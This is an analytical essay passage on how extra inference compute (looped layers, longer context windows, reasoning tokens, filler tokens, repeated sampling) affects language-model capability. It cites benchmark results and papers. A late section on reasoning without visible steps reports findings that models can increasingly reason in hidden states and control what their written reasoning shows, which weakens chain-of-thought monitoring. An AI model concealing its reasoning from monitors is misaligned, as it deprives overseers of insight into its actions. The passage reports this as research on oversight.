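Other loops did raise Qwen3-8B's scores on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, but the best of them made the model 1.8 times slower, and Qwen3-14B ran faster than the looped model. On MATH-500, looping added less than a point and took 1.7 times as long. Taking a majority vote among several answers added four to five points, and so did switching to Qwen3-14B. On AIME and on GSM8K with written reasoning, the results of looping and voting didn't clearly differ.

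Light training didn't make the loop more useful either. Without training, one loop raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 88.7% to 92.0%. After 33 million tokens of training, the versions trained with and without the loop scored within a point of each other on every benchmark. Training had given the ordinary model most of the improvement that the loop had provided.

The case for looping is strongest on devices with little memory. After the short training run, an ordinary 4B model scored 83%, compared with 48% for the looped 0.8B model, and took only about 15% longer per token on the same chip. But the 4B model needed 8.1 gigabytes of memory, while the looped model needed 1.5.

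### Does a trained loop count as new software?

The number of passes in a looped model, like Claude's effort levels, is a setting that works only because of earlier training. Increasing the smaller Ouro model's passes from two to four raised its MMLU score by 7 points without changing its weights.

Kapl and colleagues found a less clear-cut case. They trained some models by starting with few layers and repeatedly duplicating the middle ones, then letting the copies develop separately. Although these models never looped in training, running a middle block again in the finished model raised accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks by up to a factor of two, far more than such changes usually do. This is a rewired run with no new weights. It probably works because the copied layers still do similar jobs, so the block's output resembles its usual input.

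Even here, the extra compute was useful because of how the model was trained. Repeated layers give the largest and most reliable gains when the model is retrained to use them. For models with several billion weights, a few hundred million tokens of retraining have not been enough to produce these gains.

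## Does more working memory make a model more capable?

Looping gives a model more calculation for each token, while a longer context window gives it more working memory. A typical window held 2,048 tokens, according to *Structured Prompting* (2022). Several of today's models accept about a million tokens, more than *War and Peace* contains. Sotala suggested that more working memory might let a mind consider more things when making a decision, but a model may not be able to use all the text it holds.

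### What a longer window costs

The pair of entries that a model stores for each token at every layer consists of two lists of numbers: a key, which later tokens use to judge relevance, and a value, from which they take information. Attention runs several times in parallel, in units called heads, and each key-value head stores its own pair of lists. A model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per list and 2 bytes per number therefore needs

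$$2 \times 64 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes}$$

for each token, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens take about 262 GB. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the record of one very long conversation would fill more than three of them, even without the model's weights.

The amount of calculation grows too. The model compares each new token with every earlier one, so reading $n$ tokens takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons per head in each layer. That is 50 million comparisons for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. Many recent models reduce the calculation by using full attention in only some of their layers. Qwen 3.6 27B uses it in one layer in four, and the other layers keep a record of fixed size.

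Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured how a longer context window affects the cost of running three open models. With a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000, each token the model wrote cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Longer records leave room for fewer requests on the same chips.

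Prices only partly reflect this. In March 2026, Anthropic charged the same rate per token across the full million-token window of two of its models (Willison, 2026). OpenAI charged more for prompts above 272,000 tokens, and Google for prompts above 200,000.

### Reading past the trained length

Even with enough memory, a model can't simply process texts longer than any in its training. Attention depends on the order of the tokens, which most current models represent with a method called RoPE. RoPE groups the numbers in each key into pairs and rotates each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly. When the model compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and so on the distance between them. In a text longer than any in training, the slow pairs reach differences that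 never occurred in training.

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, warned that this can produce relevance scores so high that attention stops working. Their remedy was to squeeze the positions back into the familiar range. To extend a window from $L$ to $L'$ tokens, the program replaces each position $m$ with

$$m' = m\,\frac{L}{L'}$$

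If the window grows from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, token 32,000 gets position 2,000, and the next token gets position 2,000.0625. The model has never seen that position, but it lies between two that it has seen. The model still has to adapt to the finer spacing, which took Llama models up to 1,000 further training steps, or a few billion tokens according to *YaRN* (2023).

Some methods extend a model's context window without further training. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) lists NTK-aware scaling as one of them. The model encodes each token's position as a set of angles that rotate at different speeds. NTK-aware scaling leaves the fast-rotating angles mostly unchanged, since they completed many full rotations during training, and rescales the slow ones. Such methods need only small changes to the code, but *CoCA* (2023) points out that they can extend the window only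 to a limited extent.

Larger extensions combine rescaling with training. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) reports that two such methods, YaRN and LongRoPE, reached 128,000 tokens after training at 64,000 and 2 million after training at 256,000, respectively. Rescaling alone is a rewired run because the weights stay the same, but adding further training makes it retrained use.

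Training with longer windows doesn't always help either. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that performance tended to level off or fall once the training window was about 15 to 32 times as long as the average test text.

### The advertised window and the usable one

A model that accepts a million tokens may still use them badly. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used facts in the middle of a long prompt less than those near the beginning or end, a pattern they called "lost in the middle". *General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in three current models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, with texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

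The strongest models have become very good at finding facts in long texts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a test that hides eight similar passages in a long text and asks the model to reproduce the right one. On texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, a model that can find the facts in a long input can still fail to answer correctly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems by inserting unrelated essays between the information and the question. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%.

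The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In one example, the problem gave $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$, and asked for $x_3$. After 25,000 spaces, the model worked out that $x_2$ was 100, then concluded that it couldn't find $x_3$ because $x_2$ was unknown.

Finally, Du and colleagues blocked attention to the filler. The model could use only the information and the question, as in the short version, but their position numbers were 30,000 apart. Llama's score still fell from 97% to 47% on adding up three variables and from 86.1% to 66.5% on school mathematics problems. The researchers link the loss to a bias, acquired in training, toward certain positions. If they are right, the cause is related to the one that stops models from reading past their trained length, although these texts were well within Llama's advertised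 window of 128,000 tokens.

Larger models of the time lost less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still added up the variables perfectly but dropped 7 points on the mathematics problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on those problems. *Context Rot*, by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

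Models from 2026 have the same problem on harder tasks. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models with inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall of facts hardly changed with length, but performance fell steadily on tasks that require following a long series of changes. In one such task, the model reads a description of cups being swapped at 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and must then say where the balls are at one table. A person with a pen and paper could do this perfectly. At 512,000 tokens, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did about as well as random guessing, or worse, on this task and two similar ones.

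More memory can't fix this, because the model already has every swap in its context window. It needs to apply the relevant swaps in order. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers this kind of task, for which the number of written steps needed grows in proportion to the length of the input. Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code and gave the reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens. Some used up their tokens while still working through the swaps. Doubling the allowance to 32,000 tokens did not further improve results on the benchmark in general.

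How much of its context window a model can use depends on the task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) sorts tasks by how the work grows with the length of the text. In a list of 1,000 entries, finding one fact requires using one entry, classifying and counting them requires using all 1,000, and comparing every pair requires 499,500 comparisons. GPT-5 could find single facts in very long texts, but it scored 44.0% on OOLONG, a classifying and counting task with 131,000 tokens. It scored 0.1% on a version that asks about pairs, even though that text had only 32,000 tokens. Both texts fit in the model's 272,000-token window.

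### Where a larger window helps

A larger window has room for more examples of a task, and models can learn from these examples without any change to their weights. A window of 2,048 tokens typically held 5 to 100 examples, so a million tokens would hold roughly 2,400 to 49,000 of the same size.

LEAPS includes six tasks of this kind, such as predicting a strong chess player's next move from a record of that player's earlier games. More examples should make the prediction easier. Yen and colleagues found that strong models improved at first as the record grew but then got worse, and few models benefited from the longest records. In one test at 128,000 tokens, the answer in two market examples was the last number in the row. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, treated this as a general rule and ignored the rest of the data. The window held plenty of evidence against the rule, so the limit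 was in how the model learned from its examples.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, gives a more direct test, using 134 long tasks in areas such as software, science and formal mathematics. The AI works on each task for at least 12 hours, and human experts needed 57 hours on average. The team ran Claude Opus 4.8 with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. When the window filled up, the software around the model condensed the history. The team found that the larger window helped the model retain what it had learned earlier in a run. Only the window size changed, so the benefit came from the extra memory and not from new software.

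Codebases are often too large for any context window. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Even at one token per line, the code would fill a million-token window 50 times. The model must have read it in parts, so the result is evidence of skill in choosing what to read at least as much as of a large working memory.

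### Notes and summaries

A model may not need a large context window if it can keep information outside the window and fetch it when necessary. Belcak and colleagues tested this on six sets of long tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Whenever the conversation reached a limit, the model wrote a summary, and the program started a new conversation with only the original task and the summary.

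With windows of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, Opus 4.5 scored between 3.7 points lower and 5.6 points higher than with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol between 3.3 points lower and 4.4 points higher. Even summarizing after every action did little harm. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2% this way and 70.0% with its full history, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4% and 84.4%.

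These results are weaker evidence against large windows than they seem. On SWE-bench Verified and another test of computer work, half of the runs stayed within 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the model and the test, even with their full history kept, so many tasks had little history to lose. EdgeBench tasks are much longer, and the larger window improved retention on them.

Summaries also lose information. Belcak and colleagues give the example of a program that tosses coins and may later have to report any of the results. A fixed-length summary can't hold an unlimited series of random results, so it will eventually leave some out. If the program also saves the full history in a file, the model can look up the missing result.

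OpenAI has built something similar for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its coding tool. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for details the notes leave out.

Some models make better use of external memory than others. Anthropic had two models play *Slay the Spire*, a card game, with and without files for keeping notes. The notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

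Even a simple way of selecting relevant information can restore much of the accuracy a model loses on long prompts. Du and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to copy out the relevant information from a long prompt, then gave it only that copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, its score on school mathematics problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can find the relevant information.

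### Models that call themselves

In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's recursive language model, a program stores the whole prompt outside the model, as a Python variable. The model receives only the prompt's length, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. It writes code to search the text or split it up, and this code can call a language model on each piece. Each call starts with a nearly empty context window. The program saves the results in other variables, and the model combines them into an answer.

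The table gives scores for GPT-5 on four tasks. In the last column, the smaller GPT-5-mini handles the calls on pieces of the text.

| Task | Tokens of text | GPT-5 alone | With summaries | With stored text, no calls on pieces | With calls on pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research in 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
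| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG, pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

In the first two tasks, GPT-5 alone did badly partly because some or all of the texts didn't fit in its context window. Most of the improvement came from storing the text outside the window, and the additional calls added only 3 to 4 points.

The OOLONG texts did fit in the model's window, so those results are more a measure of how well the model used it. On the pairs task, summaries were useless because the answer depends on nearly every entry, but the recursive method raised the score from almost nothing to 58.0. Its 12-point gain on ordinary OOLONG is less certain, because the test had only 50 questions and each score has a standard error of about 7 points. The method also cost more there, averaging 43 cents per question instead of 14.

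Further training can make models better at managing their own context. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of recursive reading from unrelated tasks, and its scores with that method rose by a median of 28% in relative terms. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a fine-tuned Qwen model with 35 billion weights that did worse than GPT-5.4 on short OOLONG texts but matched it on texts longer than 40,000 tokens.

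The untrained versions don't change the model's weights, but they still need new software to save the notes, prompt the model for summaries or run the code the model writes. This is a larger addition than the few lines that loop a block of layers. In the recursive method, the program also does part of the task, since ordinary Python code can split a text or count entries without error.

Once the program exists, however, a setting can give it more compute. Zhang and colleagues varied how deeply the calls could nest, so that a model working on one piece could split it up and make further calls. Going from one level to three raised GPT-5's score on the pairs task from 58.0 to 76.0. For Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, going from one level to two lowered the score on ordinary OOLONG from 48.0 to 26.0, below the 36.0 it got by reading the text directly. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in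 its code, and each extra level meant more code to write and more chances for error.

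## Do more reasoning steps make a fixed model more capable?

A model can fail even with every relevant fact in its context window, as in the cup-swapping task, because it doesn't apply the facts in order. Reasoning tokens give it more steps to apply them in order. They are also the most common way to give a finished language model more compute, since they don't change its weights or layers.

### How writing adds serial compute

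Within a single pass, information travels only from the first layer to the last. Earlier layers can't use a result from the last layers because they have already run. If the model writes that result down, the next pass reads the new token in at the first layer, so every layer can work on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that long chains of serial computation in a transformer therefore have to go through the written text.

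For example, to compute $(17 \times 6 - 5) \times 3$ without writing anything down, a model has to do three operations, each depending on the one before, in one pass through its layers. If it writes "102" first, it only has to subtract 5 next, and once it has written "97", it only has to multiply by 3. It can handle a longer problem by writing more steps, without more layers.

Longer chains also have more steps that can go wrong. If each step is right with probability $p$ and nothing corrects a mistake, a chain of $n$ steps is right with probability $p^n$. A chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time with $p = 0.99$ and 90% of the time with $p = 0.999$. A large token budget therefore helps a model much more if its steps are reliable or if it corrects its errors.

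### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

Researchers usually plot accuracy against tokens on a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling covers the same distance. In Lorup's tests of Qwen3.5-9B, the points between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens lie almost on a straight line. The equation for such a line is

$$A(T) = A_0 + b \log_2 \frac{T}{T_0}$$

where $A_0$ is the accuracy at a starting budget of $T_0$ tokens, $T$ is the new budget and $b$ is the gain per doubling, here about 5.5 percentage points. The first 5.5 points take 4,000 extra tokens per problem, the next 5.5 take 8,000 and the next take 16,000. The line looks like steady progress, but each further point takes more tokens than the last. Between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the model gains about 1.4 points per thousand tokens of extra budget, and between 16,000 and 32,000 it gains about 0.3.

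The line flattens well before it reaches 100%. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens added 2.5 points, compared with about 7 if the line had stayed straight.

A straight line is also possible without gradual improvement on every problem. Suppose each problem takes some minimum number of tokens, and the model solves it whenever the budget is at least that large. If 55 problems in every 1,000 need between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, another 55 need between 8,000 and 16,000, and another 55 need between 16,000 and 32,000, the total score will rise by 5.5 points each time the budget doubles. The slope then depends on the mix of problems in the test as much as on the model. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, since they sometimes abandon a right answer, but the effect of the mix is a good reason not to expect the same slope on another test.

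### Forcing a model to keep going

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to let a model use a longer reasoning budget. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. They then controlled the length of the model's reasoning from outside, either by cutting it short or by adding "Wait" to prolong it, and called both methods budget forcing.

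| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After the training | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| After the training, with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The training made most of the difference. Budget forcing (last row) raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more correct answers on a test of 30 problems. It also added two correct answers on MATH-500 and six on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. All three scores rose, but each gain is small enough to be chance.

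Muennighoff and colleagues also found that the AIME score stopped rising after the program had blocked six of the model's attempts to finish. If the program blocked too many, the model could get stuck repeating itself. When the researchers asked the model to use up to 512 steps, it ran out of space in its context window on 12 of the 30 AIME problems, and its score fell sharply.

The word the program adds seems to matter, as well as the extra tokens. When the program twice stopped the model from ending its reasoning and added nothing, the model's score fell from 93.0% to 90.2% on MATH-500 and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA-Diamond. When the program added "Wait" each time, the MATH-500 score stayed at 93.0% and the GPQA-Diamond score rose to 59.6%. "Wait" probably works because, in ordinary text, people write it just before they correct themselves.

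Asking the model for reasoning of a certain length was unreliable. It couldn't count its tokens, even after training to do so. When the researchers asked for more steps, it made each one shorter, so the total length stayed about the same. Telling it to think for a long time worked to some extent.

### Effort settings in late 2026

Commercial models now have built-in controls for how much they reason. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, comes in three sizes with roughly five or six effort settings each. The highest setting, Ultra, has about the same effort level as the one below it but divides the work among four subagents, copies of the model that work in parallel. Users therefore can't tell from a setting's name whether the extra compute goes to more steps in sequence or to parallel work.

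Anthropic recommends starting its newest public model at the "high" level, the third of five. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that most of the gain in capability is already available at that level. Going from "medium" to "high" raised scores on most of the coding and knowledge-work tests that Anthropic tracks. Above "high", the gains vary by task. The next level, "xhigh", raised scores on Anthropic's internal coding tests slightly and used many more tokens. Anthropic recommends the top level, "max", mainly for open-ended problems such as scientific discovery and mathematics, or for measuring the most the model can do.

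The developer made these statements about its own product and gave no scores. However, they fit the independent results for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, whose index score rose from 58 to 66 as its output grew elevenfold. That is about 3.5 doublings, so each doubling added about 2.3 points. Even if the returns didn't shrink any further, another 9 points would take about 15 times as many tokens, or roughly 2 billion for the whole set of tests.

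Those tokens also take time and money. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable 5.2 at "max" wrote 275 million tokens on the current version of the index, compared with a median of 73 million for comparable models. Fable 5.2 scored 65, the highest of any model, but took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task.

Published rankings often mix different reasoning settings. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this index in October, it listed Claude Opus 5.5 at "max" with 58, GPT-6 Astra at "max" with 57 and Gemini 4 Argon at "high" with 50. Each company defines its own labels, so the scores don't compare the models at equal compute. Anthropic warns that even among its own models, the same label can mean different amounts of thinking.

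An effort setting also controls more than the number of tokens a model uses. In Claude Fable 5.2, it changes how the model thinks and how often it uses tools, for example to run code. At lower levels, the model is more likely to stop before finishing a long task. Some of the gain from higher effort therefore comes from continuing until long tasks are finished, rather than from reasoning better about hard questions.

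### Compute without words

A reasoning token gives a model more compute and also records a result that the model can use later. To separate these effects, researchers make the model read or write filler tokens, which contain no reasoning, and then answer immediately. If the extra compute helps by itself, the filler should improve the model's answers.

In early tests, extra steps did not make models more capable. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit from writing text such as "a b c d e" before solving a problem. Tamera Lanham had already found the same for Claude.

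Training can teach a model to benefit from extra steps that contain no written reasoning. In 2023, Sachin Goyal and colleagues trained small language models with a special pause token that gave the model extra passes before it had to answer. A model with 1 billion weights improved on eight of nine tasks, but the gains depended on using the pauses in both the main training and the later fine-tuning. The gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was only about one point. On some artificial tasks, specially trained transformers have done as well with rows of dots as with written reasoning.

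More recent models can use filler without any such preparation by the user. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. The models had to answer immediately. One version of the prompt contained the problem ten times, and another contained it once, followed by the numbers from 1 to 100.

| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times | Problem once, with filler |
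|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.7% |

Repetition raised the scores of four models by 8 to 17 points, far more than chance would produce. The changes for the three weakest models could all be due to chance. Filler is less reliable than repetition. It barely changed GPT-5.2's score and, for no obvious reason, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's by 21 points.

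Repeating the problem may help more than adding filler tokens because each token can draw only on earlier ones. On the first copy, the model processes the opening words without access to the rest of the question. In the second copy, every word can draw on the whole question. Filler tokens can too, but the model must first learn to do useful computation on meaningless text.

The extra text more likely helps by providing extra compute than by changing how the model interprets the prompt, though the results don't prove this. Models are sensitive to wording, and the unusual format might merely signal that a correct answer is especially important. But different signals would be unlikely to have such similar effects. On a set of 907 fairly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 45% right with no filler, 51% with counting, 50% with dots and 51% with the nonsense Latin that designers use as dummy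 text. The gain also grew with the amount of repetition. On the arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with one copy, 55.1% with two, 58.5% with three and 59.9% with five, after which the score hardly changed.

The earliest model in which Greenblatt found a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. The models that benefit from filler tend to be those that already do better without it, and the ability to use repetition seems to appear fairly suddenly as models improve. The tests can't show what in the training produced this ability. They also involved a lot of arithmetic, so the effect may occur only on problems where arithmetic limits the model's performance.

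The gain is small compared with the gain from written reasoning. On the competition problems, giving Opus 4.5 five copies of the question raised its score from 45.2% to 51.2%, while a budget of 12,000 reasoning tokens raised it to 90.6%. The extra copies therefore gave about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did. More filler didn't close the gap. Counting to 3,000 gave a score of 50.2%, slightly less than counting to 300.

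This is what one would expect from the model's structure. Filler tokens let the layers do extra work at many positions in parallel, but they don't make the chain of steps any longer. The last layer's output at one filler token never gets back to the first layer, because the program has already fixed the next token.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Models do worse on some tasks the longer they reason. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found this in tests that included counting a few objects in a question padded with irrelevant details, making predictions from data with misleading features, and solving logic puzzles with many constraints. As their reasoning grew longer, Claude models paid more attention to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's models of the time resisted these distractions but relied too much on problem framings that looked familiar.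 When the data had misleading features, models went from relying on sensible assumptions to relying on accidental patterns.

The name "inverse scaling" comes from earlier work on model size, which found that larger models do worse on some tasks because they use their extra capacity to follow misleading signals or imitate undesirable patterns in the training text. Gema and colleagues worried that training might likewise teach models to misuse extra reasoning. They designed their tasks to produce a decline, so the results show that longer reasoning can worsen performance, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

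A simple calculation shows how the same habit can help on one test and do harm on another. Suppose a model has the right answer with probability $a$ and then checks its work once more. The check turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $r$ and a right answer into a wrong one with probability $w$. Accuracy changes by

$$(1 - a)\,r - a\,w$$

If $r = 0.10$ and $w = 0.02$, the check is five times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. It adds 4 percentage points to accuracy on a difficult test where $a = 0.5$, but it still subtracts 0.8 points on an easy one where $a = 0.9$. With these numbers, repeated checking would bring accuracy on either test toward 83%, where it would stay however many more tokens the model used. This is one possible reason for the flattening in the tests with "Wait".

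People often call it overthinking when longer reasoning leads to worse answers. But long reasoning often ends in a wrong answer simply because hard problems lead to long reasoning, which doesn't show that the length caused the error. Even among several attempts at one problem, the longer ones can be wrong more often without length being the cause. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers until the model produced one whose reasoning was shorter than a chosen limit. The shortest limit, 3,500 tokens, took 655 tries on average. Accuracy was higher with the short limits than with the long ones, which seems to contradict the benefit of budget forcing on the same model and test.

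"s1: Simple test-time scaling" examines a question that the model got right under a limit of 4,000 tokens and wrong under a limit of 8,000. In the short attempt, the model found the right approach immediately, and in the long one, it backtracked a lot. The paper suggests that short attempts tend to be the ones that started well. If so, a poor start led to both the extra length and the wrong answer, and cutting off the long attempts would not have corrected them. Comparisons between short and long reasoning are more trustworthy when the experimenter sets the length, as with budget forcing or an effort setting.

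Newer models still show signs of the problem. Gemini 4 Hydrogen did worse at high effort on the vision questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, though perhaps partly by chance. Anthropic describes uneven gains above "high" effort, which is also consistent with extra reasoning being useless or harmful on some tasks. Neither is a repeat of the tests by Gema and colleagues, so it is unclear whether models of late 2026 would fail in the same ways.

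It is easier to show that extra reasoning can be wasted than that it makes a model more capable. At the "high" effort level and above, Claude Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. Anthropic found that telling the model to answer directly didn't stop the thinking at "medium" or above, so it recommends lowering the effort level for easy requests.

### What reinforcement learning adds

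A token budget is a setting, but a model must first be trained to use it. Raschka explains the training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model in early 2025. The method uses problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, then receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, plus a reward for using the right format. The training then adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded attempts more likely.

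The reward does not depend on the reasoning between the question and the answer, but the model still learned to explain intermediate steps, backtrack and correct itself. Attempts that did these things were presumably right more often, so training made them more common. These behaviors address both weaknesses of a long chain, because the model leaves fewer errors uncorrected and has a use for additional tokens.

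Developers can also train a model to answer both with and without explicit reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the Korean company LG did this with its EXAONE 4.0 models. Later training stages favored answers that were correct, brief and consistent in language. How much a model writes at a given setting therefore depends partly on its training.

To separate the effect of extra compute from that of new weights, one could compare a model before and after reinforcement learning while both write the same number of tokens. The s1 experiments come fairly close, though they used worked examples instead of reinforcement learning. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same starting model on different sets of 1,000 examples and gave each resulting model the same limit of about 30,000 reasoning tokens. On AIME, the model trained on their chosen examples scored 50.0%,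 one trained on randomly selected examples scored 36.7%, and one trained on examples selected only for variety scored 26.7%, no more than the starting model had scored before any of this training. With only 30 problems these figures are imprecise, but the 95% interval for the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 10 to 40 points, so the benefit of the same token budget depended heavily on the weights.

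That comparison gives both versions the same length limit, but they may have stopped at different points. The team also gave the original model more compute by taking a majority vote among as many as 64 of its answers, and it still didn't match the trained one. This suggests that extra compute alone can't replace the training, but it doesn't settle the question either, because it compares many independent attempts with one long attempt. Even a test at equal length would be hard to interpret. A model without that training that has to write 10,000 tokens may spend most of them repeating itself, and the result would depend on how the experimenter kept it going.

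There is also evidence that much of the skill exists before such training. In the polynomial experiment, writing out the steps more than doubled a model's score without changing its weights. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that pretraining, the main stage of training on trillions of tokens of text, exposes models to so much reasoning that 1,000 examples merely activate an ability they already have. Twenty-six minutes of training also seems too short to teach a model mathematics from scratch.

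But activation may not be a complete explanation. A DeepSeek model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on the same AIME problems, compared with 56.7% for s1 with budget forcing. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether training on 1,000 examples could match that score.

### Solving problems without visible steps

Recent models can also solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing any steps. Researchers measure this with a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt found that repeating the question made the horizon for immediate answers about 1.3 times as long in models that could use the repetition. The horizon has grown far more from older models to newer ones.

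*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning (also called chain of thought, or CoT) at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. The figure is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks in the set, and the plausible range runs from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

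Astra improved markedly on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as following a chain of lookups in which each entry points to the next. A single pass should be weakest on these tasks because it has a fixed number of steps. A change in architecture might explain the improvement. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. If so, the model still takes additional serial steps, but in its hidden states, where nobody can read them. It would also be a case of retrained use, like Ouro and Huginn.

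Pretraining seems to matter at least as much. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model, the version produced by pretraining, has lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes also help. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. OpenAI expects both trends to make models harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

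draganover collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated. A correlation can't show which ingredient is responsible, because newer models tend to differ in size, data and design at once. It does suggest that the trend will continue for as long as pretraining keeps improving. OpenAI's figures for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, measured on code that the models had not seen, show no plateau so far, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out.

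Better pretraining therefore raises the score a model reaches with a given number of reasoning tokens, while extra tokens raise the score the same weights can reach. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 at its lowest effort level scored close to Fable 5.1 at higher levels. On the mathematics and algorithms questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort did about as well as Gemini 4 Carbon with roughly a thirtieth of the reasoning tokens. Yet even for a model that does so much in each pass, fewer than 200 extra tokens raised the score by 41 points.

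## Do many attempts at the same problem help?

A longer chain of reasoning lets a model build on its earlier steps. The same compute can instead go to many separate attempts at a problem. The attempts differ because the program picks each token partly at random. Making more attempts takes no new weights and hardly any new code, since the program only has to send the same prompt again.

### Coverage

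Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one attempt is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 5%, 20 attempts give $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Coverage is the average of this chance over a set of problems.

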